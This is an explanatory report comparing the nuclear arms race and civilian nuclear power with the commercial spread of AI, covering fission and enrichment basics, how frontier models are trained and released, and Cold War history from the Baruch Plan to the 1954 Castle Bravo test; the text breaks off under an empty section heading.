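# The nuclear arms race and the commercial spread of AI: how far the comparison holds

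## How bombs, reactors and AI models are made and spread

The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union began after American aircraft dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and it lasted through the four decades of the Cold War. A civilian industry developed alongside it, using the same physics to generate electricity. Artificial intelligence (AI) has spread differently, through private companies that since late 2022 have offered general-purpose systems to almost anyone with an internet connection. These systems write, program, analyse images and carry out tasks on a computer.

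People who fear AI, sell it or want to regulate it often compare it with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons on governing AI. Whether such lessons carry over depends largely on what it takes to make each technology and what stops everyone else from having it.

### Chain reactions, steady and explosive

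Nuclear energy comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus breaks into two large fragments, gives off energy and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If at least one neutron from each fission, on average, causes another fission, the process becomes a self-sustaining chain reaction.

In a power reactor, each fission causes an average of one more. Operators use control rods to absorb surplus neutrons and keep the reaction steady, and the heat makes steam to drive a turbine. A bomb needs an average well above one. If the average were two, the number of splitting nuclei would double with each round, and eighty rounds would split roughly a kilogram of uranium in about a millionth of a second.

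To make a nuclear bomb work, the designer must bring enough uranium or plutonium together quickly, before the energy released blows it apart. If the lump is too small, too many neutrons escape through its surface and the reaction dies out. The smallest amount that can sustain the reaction is called the critical mass. The Hiroshima bomb used a "gun-type" design, which drove two pieces of uranium together. The Nagasaki bomb used implosion, in which explosives squeezed a sphere of plutonium.

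### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting and cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Most reactors, and all uranium bombs, therefore need enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) that enrichment is hard because the two forms behave almost identically in chemical reactions. They differ slightly in mass, so plants separate them by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 so little that a plant needs hundreds or thousands of them in a chain.

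The other route uses plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium over the following days. A reprocessing plant can then extract the plutonium chemically from the used fuel. This is easier than enrichment in principle, but the fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling.

No one can make a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, which are fissile materials. *Fissile Materials Basics* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2009) identifies the lack of weapon-usable fissile material as the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. A bomb requires only a small amount. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, sets its alarm threshold at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, because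 beyond those amounts it cannot exclude the possibility of a bomb.

Reactor fuel differs from bomb material mainly in how enriched the uranium is. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that at low enrichment, the mass needed for an explosive chain reaction becomes impractically large. The official boundary between low and high enrichment is 20 percent, but specialists disagree about how much safety it offers. Holdren considers a bomb at that level theoretically possible but hardly practical. The Union of Concerned Scientists holds that uranium enriched to somewhat below 20 percent can be used in a weapon, though in larger amounts.

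The distance from fuel to bomb is also shorter than the percentages suggest. The natural uranium needed for each kilogram of enriched product follows from a simple balance:

feed ÷ product = (*p* − *t*) ÷ (*f* − *t*)

Here *p* is the share of uranium-235 in the product, *f* the share in the feed and *t* the share left in the waste. With natural uranium as the feed and 0.3 percent left in the waste, a kilogram of 5 percent fuel takes 11.75 kilograms of feed, and a kilogram at 93 percent takes 232. Yet most of the enrichment work comes before the uranium reaches 5 percent. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If no uranium-235 is lost, reaching 5 percent requires removing about 860 of the other atoms, and going from there to 93 percent requires removing only about 130 more. By Holdren's calculation, a country that starts from ordinary reactor fuel has already done 71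 percent of the enrichment work for a bomb.

An enrichment plant is a clear example of dual-use technology, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Holdren estimates that about 2,900 modern centrifuges could fuel one large power reactor. The same capacity could enrich enough uranium each year for about fifteen gun-type bombs, or nearly thirty of the more efficient implosion type.

However, a country can have the material for nuclear weapons and not build them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, puts the separated plutonium in Japan at 8.6 tonnes, enough for about a thousand bombs by the IAEA's measure. Japan has no bombs, and its plutonium is under international inspection. The difficulty of getting fissile material explains why most governments and all private groups would find a bomb hard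 to build, but not why some governments that could build one have chosen not to.

### How a company trains a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Like nearly all modern AI, it is a neural network, a set of simple calculating units arranged in layers and joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Developers find these weights by training the model rather than writing them by hand.

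Training draws on data, algorithms and compute. Staff filter and clean the data, which are mostly text, images and code, much of it from the internet. The algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure for correcting it. A language model's network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next; the procedure measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to repeat this correction across billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

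The result is a broadly informed but unpolished model. In the next stage, post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and reward outputs that people prefer or, in areas such as mathematics and code, that a computer can confirm are correct. Much recent progress has come from this stage and from letting models use more compute on each question once they are in use. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

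All of that spending goes into producing the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes the trained model work. Anyone who has the file can copy it without repeating the training, and the copy needs only storage space, whereas each additional bomb needs about 25 more kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Running the copy still takes chips, and serving millions of people takes large data centres.

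Developers can also copy part of a model's ability without the file through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a teacher, it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can shorten the time others need to catch up.

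### An app, a paid interface or a download

Most people use AI models through an app such as ChatGPT. The weights stay on computers the AI company controls, and users see only their own prompts and the model's replies. Businesses often pay for an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. In both cases, the AI company can monitor use, block a customer, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model.

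Developers lose control over a model once others can download it. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta in the United States have released such models. The term "open source" usually overstates how open they are, because most of these developers withhold the training data and code. Open weights let a hospital run a model without sending records to an outside firm, and let researchers adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. They also make it much easier for a hostile user to remove the safeguards. A hosting site can delete its copy, but no one can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

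Weights could also spread through theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. The contrast holds for copying a model, but less well for making a frontier model, which still requires a great deal of scarce equipment.

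### Races, limits and who holds what

An arms race is a rivalry in which each side adds weapons because the other does, or because it believes the other does. The American and Soviet build-up is the standard example. A mistaken estimate of the rival's strength can drive a race just as a correct one can.

In this report, "proliferation" on its own means the spread of a weapon or dangerous capability to new holders, as when enrichment technology passed illicitly from Pakistan to North Korea and Iran. Specialists also speak of "vertical proliferation" when an existing arsenal grows or improves.

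Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the potential attacker expect to lose too much from it. A submarine hidden at sea with nuclear missiles deters attack because its crew could still retaliate after a surprise attack had destroyed the bases on land.

Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or use of weapons, usually with some way to check that the limits are kept. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped their long-range nuclear forces and required each country to declare data about them. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and Kristensen and Korda note that outside analysts lost those declarations as a source.

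Few states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 percent of which belonged to Russia and the United States. Civilian reactors are more widespread, with 415 operating in 31 countries that month, according to the IAEA's *In Operation & Suspended Operation* table. They supplied around 9 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, according to *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. Individuals use AI directly, and Bengio and colleagues put the number using leading systems each week at 700 million or more by early 2026.

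| Technology | Who makes it | Who owns it | Who uses it | What limits its spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Governments and their contractors | Nine states | Armed forces, chiefly for deterrence | Fissile material, inspections, treaties and governments' own choices |
| Nuclear power | Reactor builders and fuel suppliers, some of them state-owned | Public and private electricity companies | Electricity customers in 31 countries | Construction cost, government licences and access to fuel |
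| Frontier AI models | A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese | The developers, though anyone may hold a copy of an open-weight model | The public, businesses and governments | For training: compute, money and skilled staff. For copying released weights: very little |

### Three comparisons and a test

Hatz found scholars comparing AI to nuclear technology for quite different purposes. In public argument, people often conflate three of the comparison's meanings.

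People compare AI with nuclear weapons, nuclear power and the Cold War arms race. The comparison with weapons is about the harm a capability could do and who might get hold of it, and it leads to proposals to guard model weights or restrict chip sales. The comparison with nuclear power treats AI as a useful industry whose accidents can injure people who never agreed to the risk. It leads to proposals for safety standards, outside inspectors and rules on who pays for damage. The comparison with the Cold War race is about how rivals behave when they fear falling behind, which may be much the same whether they are competing over warheads, satellites or software.

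Evidence for one of these comparisons can be worthless for another. Anyone can download a capable model, which matters a great deal when comparing AI with nuclear weapons but does not establish whether American and Chinese leaders are speeding up out of fear of each other. A good safety record at power stations would be weak evidence about whether rival governments can agree on limits.

Similarities are also easy to find. Both technologies are powerful and dual-use, and both began in scientific research, but the same is true of aviation and chemistry. A stricter test is to identify what produced an outcome in the nuclear case and count the likeness only if the same mechanism is present in AI. Hatz fairly argues that an analogy can supply warnings and ideas without any close similarity. But anyone who uses nuclear history to predict what will happen with AI, or to promise that a nuclear remedy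 will work again, needs to show that the mechanism is the same.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that compute and uranium are both costly physical inputs with safe and harmful uses, and that both have measurable grades of quality, such as a chip's operations per watt or uranium's level of enrichment. Few states have the bomb although many run reactors, partly because every bomb uses up a scarce material that inspectors can weigh and account for. Training a frontier model also requires a scarce physical input, so the comparison holds at least in part for training. It fails for a model whose weights are already public, because the next holder does not need the chips that trained it.

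## The weapons build-up and the fear of falling behind, 1945 to 1964

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and at first it had hardly any. *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* gives official totals that the Department of Energy had kept secret until that year. It lists two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947. By 1964 the United States had more than 29,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 5,000, and Britain, France and China had all tested bombs. American leaders feared for much of this period that they were behind or soon would be, but no later count of warheads supports that fear.

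### The Baruch Plan

The first serious attempt to prevent a race focused on fissile material. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority in Tennessee, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all such material. According to a history from Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the committee had little faith in inspection as a means of control. Inspectors at a national enrichment plant would have to judge what its owners intended. If only the Authority could lawfully run enrichment plants, finding one in national hands would be enough to prove a violation.

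President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the idea to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added penalties for violators. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's office of scientific information, he insisted that punishment be "immediate and certain" and that no member of the Security Council be able to veto it. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that condition came from Truman, who refused to give up the weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

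Baruch spoke on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban and destroy all nuclear weapons and then settle the controls. The two sides were also disagreeing about who should take the larger risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs without a reliable way to check whether anyone else was making them. The dispute over the veto made agreement harder, because the veto was Moscow's main protection in an organisation where most members sided with Washington.

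Soviet documents suggest that milder wording would not have saved the Baruch Plan, though its penalties are often blamed for its failure. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's personal files, which show some movement in the Soviet position. In October 1946 a scientific adviser complained that the delegation appeared to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. Yet Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals that December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never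 have given up building a bomb, and understood that Truman would not give up the ones he had.

The country with the lead would not give it up until checks were in place, while its rival refused to accept checks until it had caught up. Having one authority own all fissile material might have dealt with cheating, but it could not settle this disagreement over the order of steps.

### The Soviet test of 1949

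The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. In 1946 the agency's analysts had estimated a range of 1950 to 1953, and after further study they increasingly favoured the later years.

Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows that CIA analysts estimated when the Soviet Union would have a bomb mainly from its uranium supply. Pre-war geological surveys indicated that the country had little high-grade ore, and the Americans and British had secured the supplies elsewhere. The analysts also assumed that Soviet engineers would take about as long over each step as American engineers had. They did not account for the help the Soviet programme got from spies, captured German scientists and published American material, or for the advantage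 of knowing that a bomb would work.

The analysts had better evidence than their geological figures. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. Chemists could use it to extract uranium metal from ore, and the United States was then making only 3 to 5 tons of it a year. With that much calcium, Soviet plants could have been producing as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts judged that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for that and kept to their geological figures, but Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about. Steury accepts that poor ore hindered the Soviet programme, but the analysts were wrong to treat it as a barrier.

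According to David (2020), which draws on declassified files, American intelligence agencies still failed to foresee practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, including the first tests of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Officials who have repeatedly underestimated a rival have good reason to avoid doing so again, which may partly explain why the errors of the later 1950s were overestimates.

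### Hydrogen bombs, bombers and Sputnik

The Soviet test quickly settled an American argument about whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. This weapon uses a fission explosion to compress and heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, and it can be far more powerful than a bomb that relies on fission alone. In October 1949, Truman's scientific advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against developing it. Truman overruled them in January 1950, largely because the Soviet Union might build one anyway. The Korean War began five months later, and American military spending more than tripled.

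The first American thermonuclear device, tested in November 1952, released the energy of about 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), some 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon the following August. CIA historians, quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, called the interval "a scant nine months". That is a little generous to the Soviet designers, whose device was much weaker and of a different type. They didn't test a true equivalent until November 1955, so Truman's decision gave the United States a lead of three years at most.

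It also transformed the American arsenal. According to Energy Department figures, the number of warheads rose nearly fivefold, from 1,169 in 1953 to 5,543 in 1957. Their combined explosive power rose about 240-fold, from 73 megatons to 17,546.

The next scare was about the bombers needed to carry these weapons. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, Soviet pilots flew what looked like a large fleet of new long-range bombers past the crowd, apparently by circling back out of sight and passing again. American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have many hundreds within a few years, and Congress then gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Dwight Eisenhower had requested. According to Gresham, a military historian, belief in this "bomber gap" collapsed within weeks of July 1956, when the CIA's U-2 spy planes began flying deep into Soviet territory. Tables that Robert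 Norris and Thomas Cochran compiled in 1997, available from the Federation of American Scientists, list 40 Soviet long-range bombers in 1956 and 121 in 1960. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) lists American purchases of 744 B-52s and 2,041 shorter-range B-47s.

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a version of the missile it had tested that August. The launch made it clear that Soviet rockets would soon be able to reach American cities. Livingston, a Harvard business professor, said in the speech *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* that the United States was lagging in the arms race, and blamed American military planners for starting on the ICBM too late. Vice-President Richard Nixon had also addressed the conference where Livingston spoke.

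The warhead counts give a very different picture. The American numbers below are official figures from the 1993 release and the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet numbers are estimates by Norris and Hans Kristensen, reproduced in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a page from CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimate) | American warheads for each Soviet one |
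|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 10 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 660 | 8 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | 12 |
| 1964 | 29,463 | 5,221 | 6 |

The Soviet figures could be somewhat inaccurate without changing the overall picture. The National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) puts the American lead during the build-up at six to ten years. This is consistent with the table, in which the Soviet total for 1964 is roughly the American total for 1957. In 1960 alone, American plants built 7,178 weapons, nearly twenty a day. Totals are a limited measure because warheads vary greatly in destructive power, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) cautions. They also include weapons with too short a range to reach the other superpower.

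### The missile gap

The missile gap was the mistaken American belief of the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States had eight times as many warheads, but it had good reason to worry, because most of its weapons that could reach the Soviet Union depended on bombers parked at a limited number of bases. An ICBM could arrive in about half an hour, and nobody could shoot it down. A fairly small missile force might therefore destroy a much larger bomber force on the ground, leaving little to retaliate with. Whether that danger was real in 1959 or 1960 depended on how many missiles the Soviet Union would have by then.

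The best-known statement of the danger began as a study of fallout shelters. The National Security Council authorised the work in April 1957, and more than ninety people contributed, according to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The report is usually named after the panel's chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, although illness kept him from directing the later work. The panel presented *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957) to the council on 7 November, five weeks after Sputnik. The panel warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to launch a missile attack to which American bombers would be "almost completely vulnerable", and that delay would bring an unacceptable risk.

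The Security Resources Panel (1957), better known as the Gaither committee, recommended increasing the planned initial force of ICBMs from 80 to 600 and the number of intermediate-range missiles to be based overseas from 60 to 240. It wanted bomber crews ready to take off within 7 to 22 minutes, and their aircraft dispersed to more airfields and protected by blast shelters. It also proposed fallout shelters for the whole population. The programme would have cost about $44 billion over five years, including $25 billion for civil defence.

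Some of this was good advice even if the Soviet Union built few missiles, because a bomber force that cannot survive an attack is a poor deterrent and a tempting target. The case for 600 missiles was weaker. The panel wrote that it had found no evidence to refute the view that Soviet intentions were expansionist, which put the burden of proof on anyone who doubted that view. It then based its estimates on what Soviet industry seemed able to produce. In a footnote, it conceded that nobody could know the individual figures precisely, but described their approximate size as well established. The panel estimated that the Soviet Union had fissile material for at least 1,500 weapons. Norris and Kristensen later estimated that it had 660 weapons at the time.

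The intelligence agencies made a similar leap from capacity to numbers. Their joint estimates, since declassified, show how the forecasts moved:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes ready at some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Capacity to have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or at the latest in 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
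| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in existence |

The 1958 figures described what Soviet factories could produce if the leadership gave the work priority. Newspapers and speeches presented them as forecasts of what the Soviet Union would produce. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* adds that people were comparing the missiles the United States had officially planned with mistaken estimates of those the Soviet Union might build, so the gap was never a difference between two existing forces.

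Soviet leaders had chosen not to build many of their first ICBMs because the missile was enormous, took hours to prepare and needed a vast launch site that an enemy could easily find and bomb. They put more effort into shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe and waited for a better long-range design.

U-2 pilots had photographed the test ranges without finding any large deployment, but they had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights over it stopped when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960. That August the Air Force recovered the first film capsule from Corona, a secret American reconnaissance satellite. Its film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. After a year of such pictures, along with information from a Soviet officer spying for the West, the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers in September 1961. The Federation of American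 Scientists tables show 11 warheads on Soviet ICBMs at the end of that year. The forecast of February 1960 had been too high by a factor of at least five, and the figure of 500 by a factor of at least twenty.

Several people and institutions had benefited from the mistake. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election and won narrowly. Air Force intelligence gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and the Air Force stood to receive most of the new American ones. The Army and Navy, which were competing for the same money, gave lower estimates. Missile manufacturers won contracts. Khrushchev also gained for a time, because he could press harder over Berlin while others believed the Soviet Union was ahead.

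None of this proves that anyone invented the gap. The CIA calls the old forecasts reasonable but wrong. Although the agency is judging its own work, that verdict is fair for 1957, when there were no satellite pictures and the Soviet Union had just beaten the Americans into space. The confidence with which politicians still repeated the numbers in 1960 is harder to defend. Historians disagree about how much Kennedy should have learned from his official briefings. In February 1961, a few weeks after Kennedy took office, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters that there was no gap in the Soviet Union's favour, and the White House promptly disowned the remark.

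The build-up was already under way by then. Eisenhower had rejected the shelters and most of the spending that the Gaither panel wanted, but had enlarged the missile programme and put more bombers on alert. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more submarines to carry Polaris missiles and for double the capacity to produce Minuteman, a new ICBM that crews could fire within minutes. He did not reverse these increases after the September estimate. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, counts 13 warheads on American ICBMs in 1960 and 627 in 1963. The programme eventually produced 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines, more than some of Kennedy's advisers thought the country needed. Norris records that General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, had suggested 10,000 Minutemen.

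In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. That ended Khrushchev's bluff and left the Soviet Union facing a real missile gap in the United States' favour. Khrushchev tried to place missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to narrow the gap quickly, and a large Soviet ICBM programme followed. It produced the missile force that Americans had feared, several years later than they had expected and partly in response to the force they had built against it.

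### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, had worked out between the world wars how two countries might arm against each other without either wanting a race. Richardson's model consists of two equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The terms *ky* and *lx* are the reactions, which make each country build faster the more arms the other has. The terms *ax* and *by* are the restraints, such as cost and public weariness, which grow with a country's own arsenal. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a country to arm even against a rival with no weapons.

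Arms stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. Solving the pair gives

*x* = (*kh* + *bg*) ÷ (*ab* − *kl*)  and  *y* = (*lg* + *ah*) ÷ (*ab* − *kl*)

If the grievances are positive, the two sides settle at these levels only if *ab* > *kl*, that is, if the product of the restraints exceeds the product of the reactions. If *y* rises by one unit, the first country eventually adds *k*/*a* units in reply, and the second then adds *l*/*b* units for each of those. When the product of these fractions, *kl*/*ab*, is below one, each round is smaller than the last and the race dies down, but when it is above one, each round is larger.

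If two identical countries have *a* = *b* = 0.5, *k* = *l* = 0.4 and *g* = *h* = 10, then *ab* is 0.25 and *kl* is 0.16. Because *ab* is larger than *kl*, the race has a limit, and both sides settle at 9 ÷ 0.09 = 100 units.

If each side overestimates the other's arsenal by 20 percent, it reacts to 1.2 times the true level, which has the same effect as raising *k* and *l* from 0.4 to 0.48. Both sides then settle at 10 ÷ (0.5 − 0.48) = 500. This is five times the level they would reach without the error, because each side's excessive response adds real weapons, which the other side then overestimates. At 25 percent, the restraints no longer outweigh the reactions, and there is no level at which the two sides settle. At 50 percent, *k* and *l* are in effect 0.6, *kl* is 0.36, and the race accelerates without limit.

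Only one side made the missile gap error, and the model can represent this too. If the first country overestimates the second's arms by 50 percent while the second estimates accurately, *kl* is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, just below 0.25. The first country settles at 1,100 and the second at 900, which is nine times what the second would have had without the first's error.

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from the Cold War. The mechanism they illustrate depends on beliefs about a rival rather than on nuclear weapons, so it could recur elsewhere, including in claims of an AI gap.

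The model leaves out much of what happened between 1945 and 1964. In the model, an error has no lasting effect, and both sides drift back to 100 once the first country corrects it. Kennedy, however, kept building after satellites had corrected the American error. Programmes acquire contracts, bases and defenders in Congress, so cancelling a missile is much harder than not ordering it in the first place. The model also treats all arms as one quantity, so a missile on a hidden submarine counts the same as a bomber on an exposed runway. The bomber invites attack, whereas the submarine may ease a rival's fear of being attacked first, or at least give its owner less reason to fire early. The two governments in the model also cannot talk to each other and agree to stop.

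The model also does not easily explain the size of the American stockpile. In 1960 the United States was building nearly twenty weapons a day, when the Soviet Union had about 1,600 in all. One could fit this by choosing a very large *k* or *g*, but that would only label the cause without identifying it. Norris looks for the causes inside the United States. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines competed for nuclear roles, and each found uses for the weapons: artillery shells, depth charges, even a bazooka called the Davy Crockett whose lethal radius was said to exceed its range. An Army general told Congress in 1956 and 1957 that his service alone required 151,000 nuclear weapons. Officials believed that the next technical advance would bring lasting superiority, though the Soviet Union eventually matched each one. In Norris's view, deterrence was also a flexible enough idea to justify any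 number that anyone proposed.

Norris goes a little far in contending that all the numbers were arbitrary. Planners derived them from lists of targets, although the lists grew as weapons became available. Norris does not deny that the two sides reacted to each other, and writes that each Soviet achievement pushed the Americans to look for an answer. The fairest reading is that fear of the Soviet Union got the programmes approved and that rivalry among the services did much to determine their size.

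### Britain, France and China

Richardson's two equations also cover only two countries, and by 1964 three more had the bomb. Britain first tested one in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964. All three had security reasons, wanted great-power status and distrusted an ally, but the timing of their decisions suggests that these motives differed in importance.

British scientists had helped to build the wartime bomb, and their government expected the partnership to continue, but in August 1946 Congress passed a law that ended it. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a bomb alone, two and a half years before the Soviet Union tested its first. Security was one reason, since the Americans might withdraw from Europe, as they had after the First World War, and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union. Prestige was also prominent. Ernest Bevin,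 the foreign secretary, had just had a bruising conversation with his American counterpart and wanted a British bomb with a Union Jack on top of it. The wish to regain American cooperation best explains what Britain did next. Its governments used their own weapons to win that cooperation back, and succeeded in 1958, a year after Britain had begun testing hydrogen bombs.

French officials started secret work on a bomb several years before Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958, under governments that had little else in common with him. His constant talk of national greatness is why France is often treated as the clearest case of a country seeking the bomb for prestige, but doubts about American protection also mattered. France lost a war in Indochina in 1954. In 1956 it invaded Egypt with Britain and Israel to regain control of the Suez Canal. The Soviet Union then hinted at rocket attacks,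 and the United States forced its allies to withdraw. Many in Paris concluded that they could not rely on American protection when French and American interests differed. France therefore wanted a bomb partly to depend less on the Americans, unlike Britain, which had wanted one partly to get closer to them. De Gaulle later argued more generally that once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, no president would sacrifice New York to save Paris.

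Security was China's main motive for building the bomb. American officials had hinted at using nuclear weapons during the Korean War, in which Chinese troops fought American ones. Mao Zedong's government decided to build its own in January 1955, during a military crisis with the American-backed government on Taiwan. Prestige was also a motive, since Mao believed other countries would not take China seriously without the bomb. The Soviet Union at first provided designs, equipment and advisers, and promised a sample bomb. It withdrew the promise in 1959 and the advisers in 1960, as the two governments fell out, and China finished the work alone. Soviet help had sped up China's work, but the split gave Mao a second nuclear-armed power to worry about.

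Britain, France and China did not try to match the superpowers. They wanted enough weapons to deter an attack and to have influence with their allies, and a few hundred at most would do for that. In the count that CNDP reproduces, Britain had 310 warheads in 1964, France had 4 and China had 1. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that governments have built more than 125,000 nuclear warheads since 1945, and that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, built about 97 percent of them. The spread of the bomb to new states was a separate problem from the race between the two largest arsenals, and a measure that slowed one would not necessarily slow the other.

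## Fallout, protest and the partial test ban, 1954 to 1963

From 1954 people worried about fallout as well as nuclear attack, because radioactive debris from weapons tests was getting into their food. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history based on declassified American documents.

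### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. They had expected 6 megatons and got 15, a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The bomb stood on a coral reef, and its fireball sucked up pulverised coral, which mixed with the radioactive remains of the bomb and came down as fallout. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb that caused much less fallout, because its fireball never touched the ground.

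Ash fell on inhabited islands more than a hundred miles from Bikini. American forces evacuated 236 islanders, but they took two days to reach Rongelap and Utirik, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). In April representatives of the islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, or at least secure safety precautions and compensation. American officials replied that the tests served peace and security, and that there was no medical reason to expect lasting harm. Later government studies found high rates of thyroid disease among people exposed to the fallout.

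The test became world news because of a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. Its crew of 23 were fishing 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the US Navy had drawn to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health. By later estimates, they received about 75 times the maximum dose allowed for staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons. American specialists refused on security grounds to tell the Japanese doctors what the ash contained. Crew member Aikichi Kuboyama died that September of a liver illness. The National Security Archive calls radiation a possible aggravating cause, while Burr and Montford are certain it played a part. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for the losses from Bravo and other tests.

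India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, responded to Bravo by calling for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed forces, rejected the idea within weeks. They argued that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could catch up by breaking an agreement that the Americans kept.

### How strontium-90 reached children

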